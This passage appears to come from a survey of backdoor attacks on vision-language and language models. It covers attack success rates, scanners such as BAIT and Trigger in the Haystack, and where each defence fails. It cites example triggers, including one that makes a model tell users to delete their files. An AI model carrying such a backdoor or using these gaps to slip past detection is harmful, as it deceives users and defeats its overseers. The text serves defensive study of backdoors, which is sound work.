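A trigger in a regression model could change every output but leave the variance as high as before, so a search for nearly constant outputs would miss it. This would be a regression counterpart of an all-to-all backdoor. Du and colleagues exclude this case by defining the attack as one that produces a fixed target vector.

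### Models that describe images in words

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written instruction and generates text, rather than selecting from a fixed list of classes. An attacker can choose a concept as the target, such as a person, a road sign or a website link, and no list of sentences would cover every way of expressing it.

In *MTAttack*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) planted up to four targets in three such models (MiniGPT-v2, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL), each triggered by its own faint pattern. They optimised the patterns together so that images with different triggers had clearly different internal features. On two sets of captioned photographs, the four-target attack succeeded 95.6 to 99.4 per cent of the time.

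They also measured target confusion, the share of outputs that contain one of the attacker's targets but not the intended one. For MTAttack, this was at most 4.3 per cent with four targets. The older attacks they adapted for comparison often did much worse. On one dataset, with SIG, which uses a striped pattern, LLaVA-1.5 produced the intended target 27.9 per cent of the time and another target 69.4 per cent. The model almost always detected a trigger, but chose the intended target only slightly more often than the 25 per cent expected by chance.

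Wang, Pang and colleagues then tested several defences. A detector for poisoned training samples had an AUROC of 0.69, and the attack still succeeded 96.8 per cent of the time after they removed the 20 per cent of samples it ranked most suspicious. When they blurred, cropped or compressed the images, the success rate was between 95.5 and 97.4 per cent, but they had optimised the triggers to survive these changes. After further training on clean data, up to twice the amount used for poisoning, the success rate was still above 80 per cent.

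These results show that the backdoor is hard to remove, but not that having several targets is the reason. The defence tests include no matching single-target version and no search for a trigger.

### Language models

Language models also have too many possible outputs to test each one. A defender could search for the trigger and the target together, but *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that such a search tends to oscillate without settling on either.

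BAIT, a scanner that won the two language-model rounds of TrojAI, searches for the target without looking for the trigger. A language model produces text by predicting each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. If the attacker's target is a fixed sentence, the model learns both the trigger and the order of the tokens in that sentence during training. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* explains that the first token of the target can therefore be enough to make the model produce the rest without the trigger.

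The defender tries every token in the vocabulary as the possible first token of a target, adding each one to a set of clean prompts. If the token does begin a target, the continuation should stay much the same across prompts, whereas after an ordinary token it varies with the prompt. A vocabulary may have about 150,000 tokens, so the search is long but finite.

BAIT counts any candidate sequence that scores above a threshold as a target, so several targets should not cause the failure seen in the outlier test. Two targets that begin with the same words could be harder to find, because the model might divide the probability between them where they differ. BAIT's proof also relies on assumptions about training, and the TrojAI report warns that real models can deviate from them enough for the scanner to miss a target.

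BAIT's more serious limit is that it needs a target with fixed wording. *Lethe* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a model repeat a planted step in its reasoning and then give incorrect answers. These answers can differ between questions, so BAIT may have no fixed sentence to recover. Language models can thus have the same two kinds of backdoor as classifiers, and BAIT suits only the kind in which the trigger alone decides the output.

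Microsoft's scanner Trigger in the Haystack looks for backdoors without knowing the trigger or the target in advance. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner tries to make the model reproduce poisoned training examples it has memorised, looks for recurring pieces of text in them and tests these as possible triggers. It detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 25 per cent. The method may also miss triggers that depend on the context.

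Another approach replaces the target with a measure of harm. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) searches for the trigger m that makes the output as malicious as possible:

m* = arg max over m of Maliciousness(L(m ⊕ x))

Here L is the language model, and m ⊕ x is the prompt x with the trigger placed in front of it. The defender does not have to guess the attacker's target, but the formula returns only one trigger.

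This could be a problem for a model with several backdoors. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports planting the same eight backdoors on each of four models, each succeeding at least 87 per cent of the time. Each trigger is an unusual word with its own target. For example, "flummoxed" produces an instruction to delete the user's files, and "widdershins" produces the statement that the moon is made of green cheese. If one model held both, a search for the most malicious output would probably find the instruction to delete files and miss the statement about the moon. These models also fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right, so BAIT's argument about the next token does not directly apply to them.

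When a language model serves as a classifier, for example to sort reviews as positive or negative, the defender again has a list of classes. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) picks a candidate target class and builds a trigger word by word, looking for a phrase that causes many confident errors. Ordinary words can give false signals, since adding "excellent" to a review may make it look positive without any backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore penalises triggers that move the model's internal features in the same direction as normal examples of the candidate class. Its search could still have trouble with an all-to-all backdoor, because the real trigger would send only some of the texts to any one class.

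A defender can also test how easily a model learns a new backdoor. *BackFlush* (2026) finds that a model with existing backdoors starts with a lower loss on new ones than a clean model does. In tests on a small Llama model, this gap stayed about the same whether the model had one backdoor or nine. The method needs no target, so it is promising for models with several targets. However, the test varied only the number of backdoors, which may have shared a target.

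*Lethe* uses "multi-trigger" for attacks in which two or more triggers must appear together, as in N-to-One. A defence that stops these attacks may not work when each trigger has its own target.
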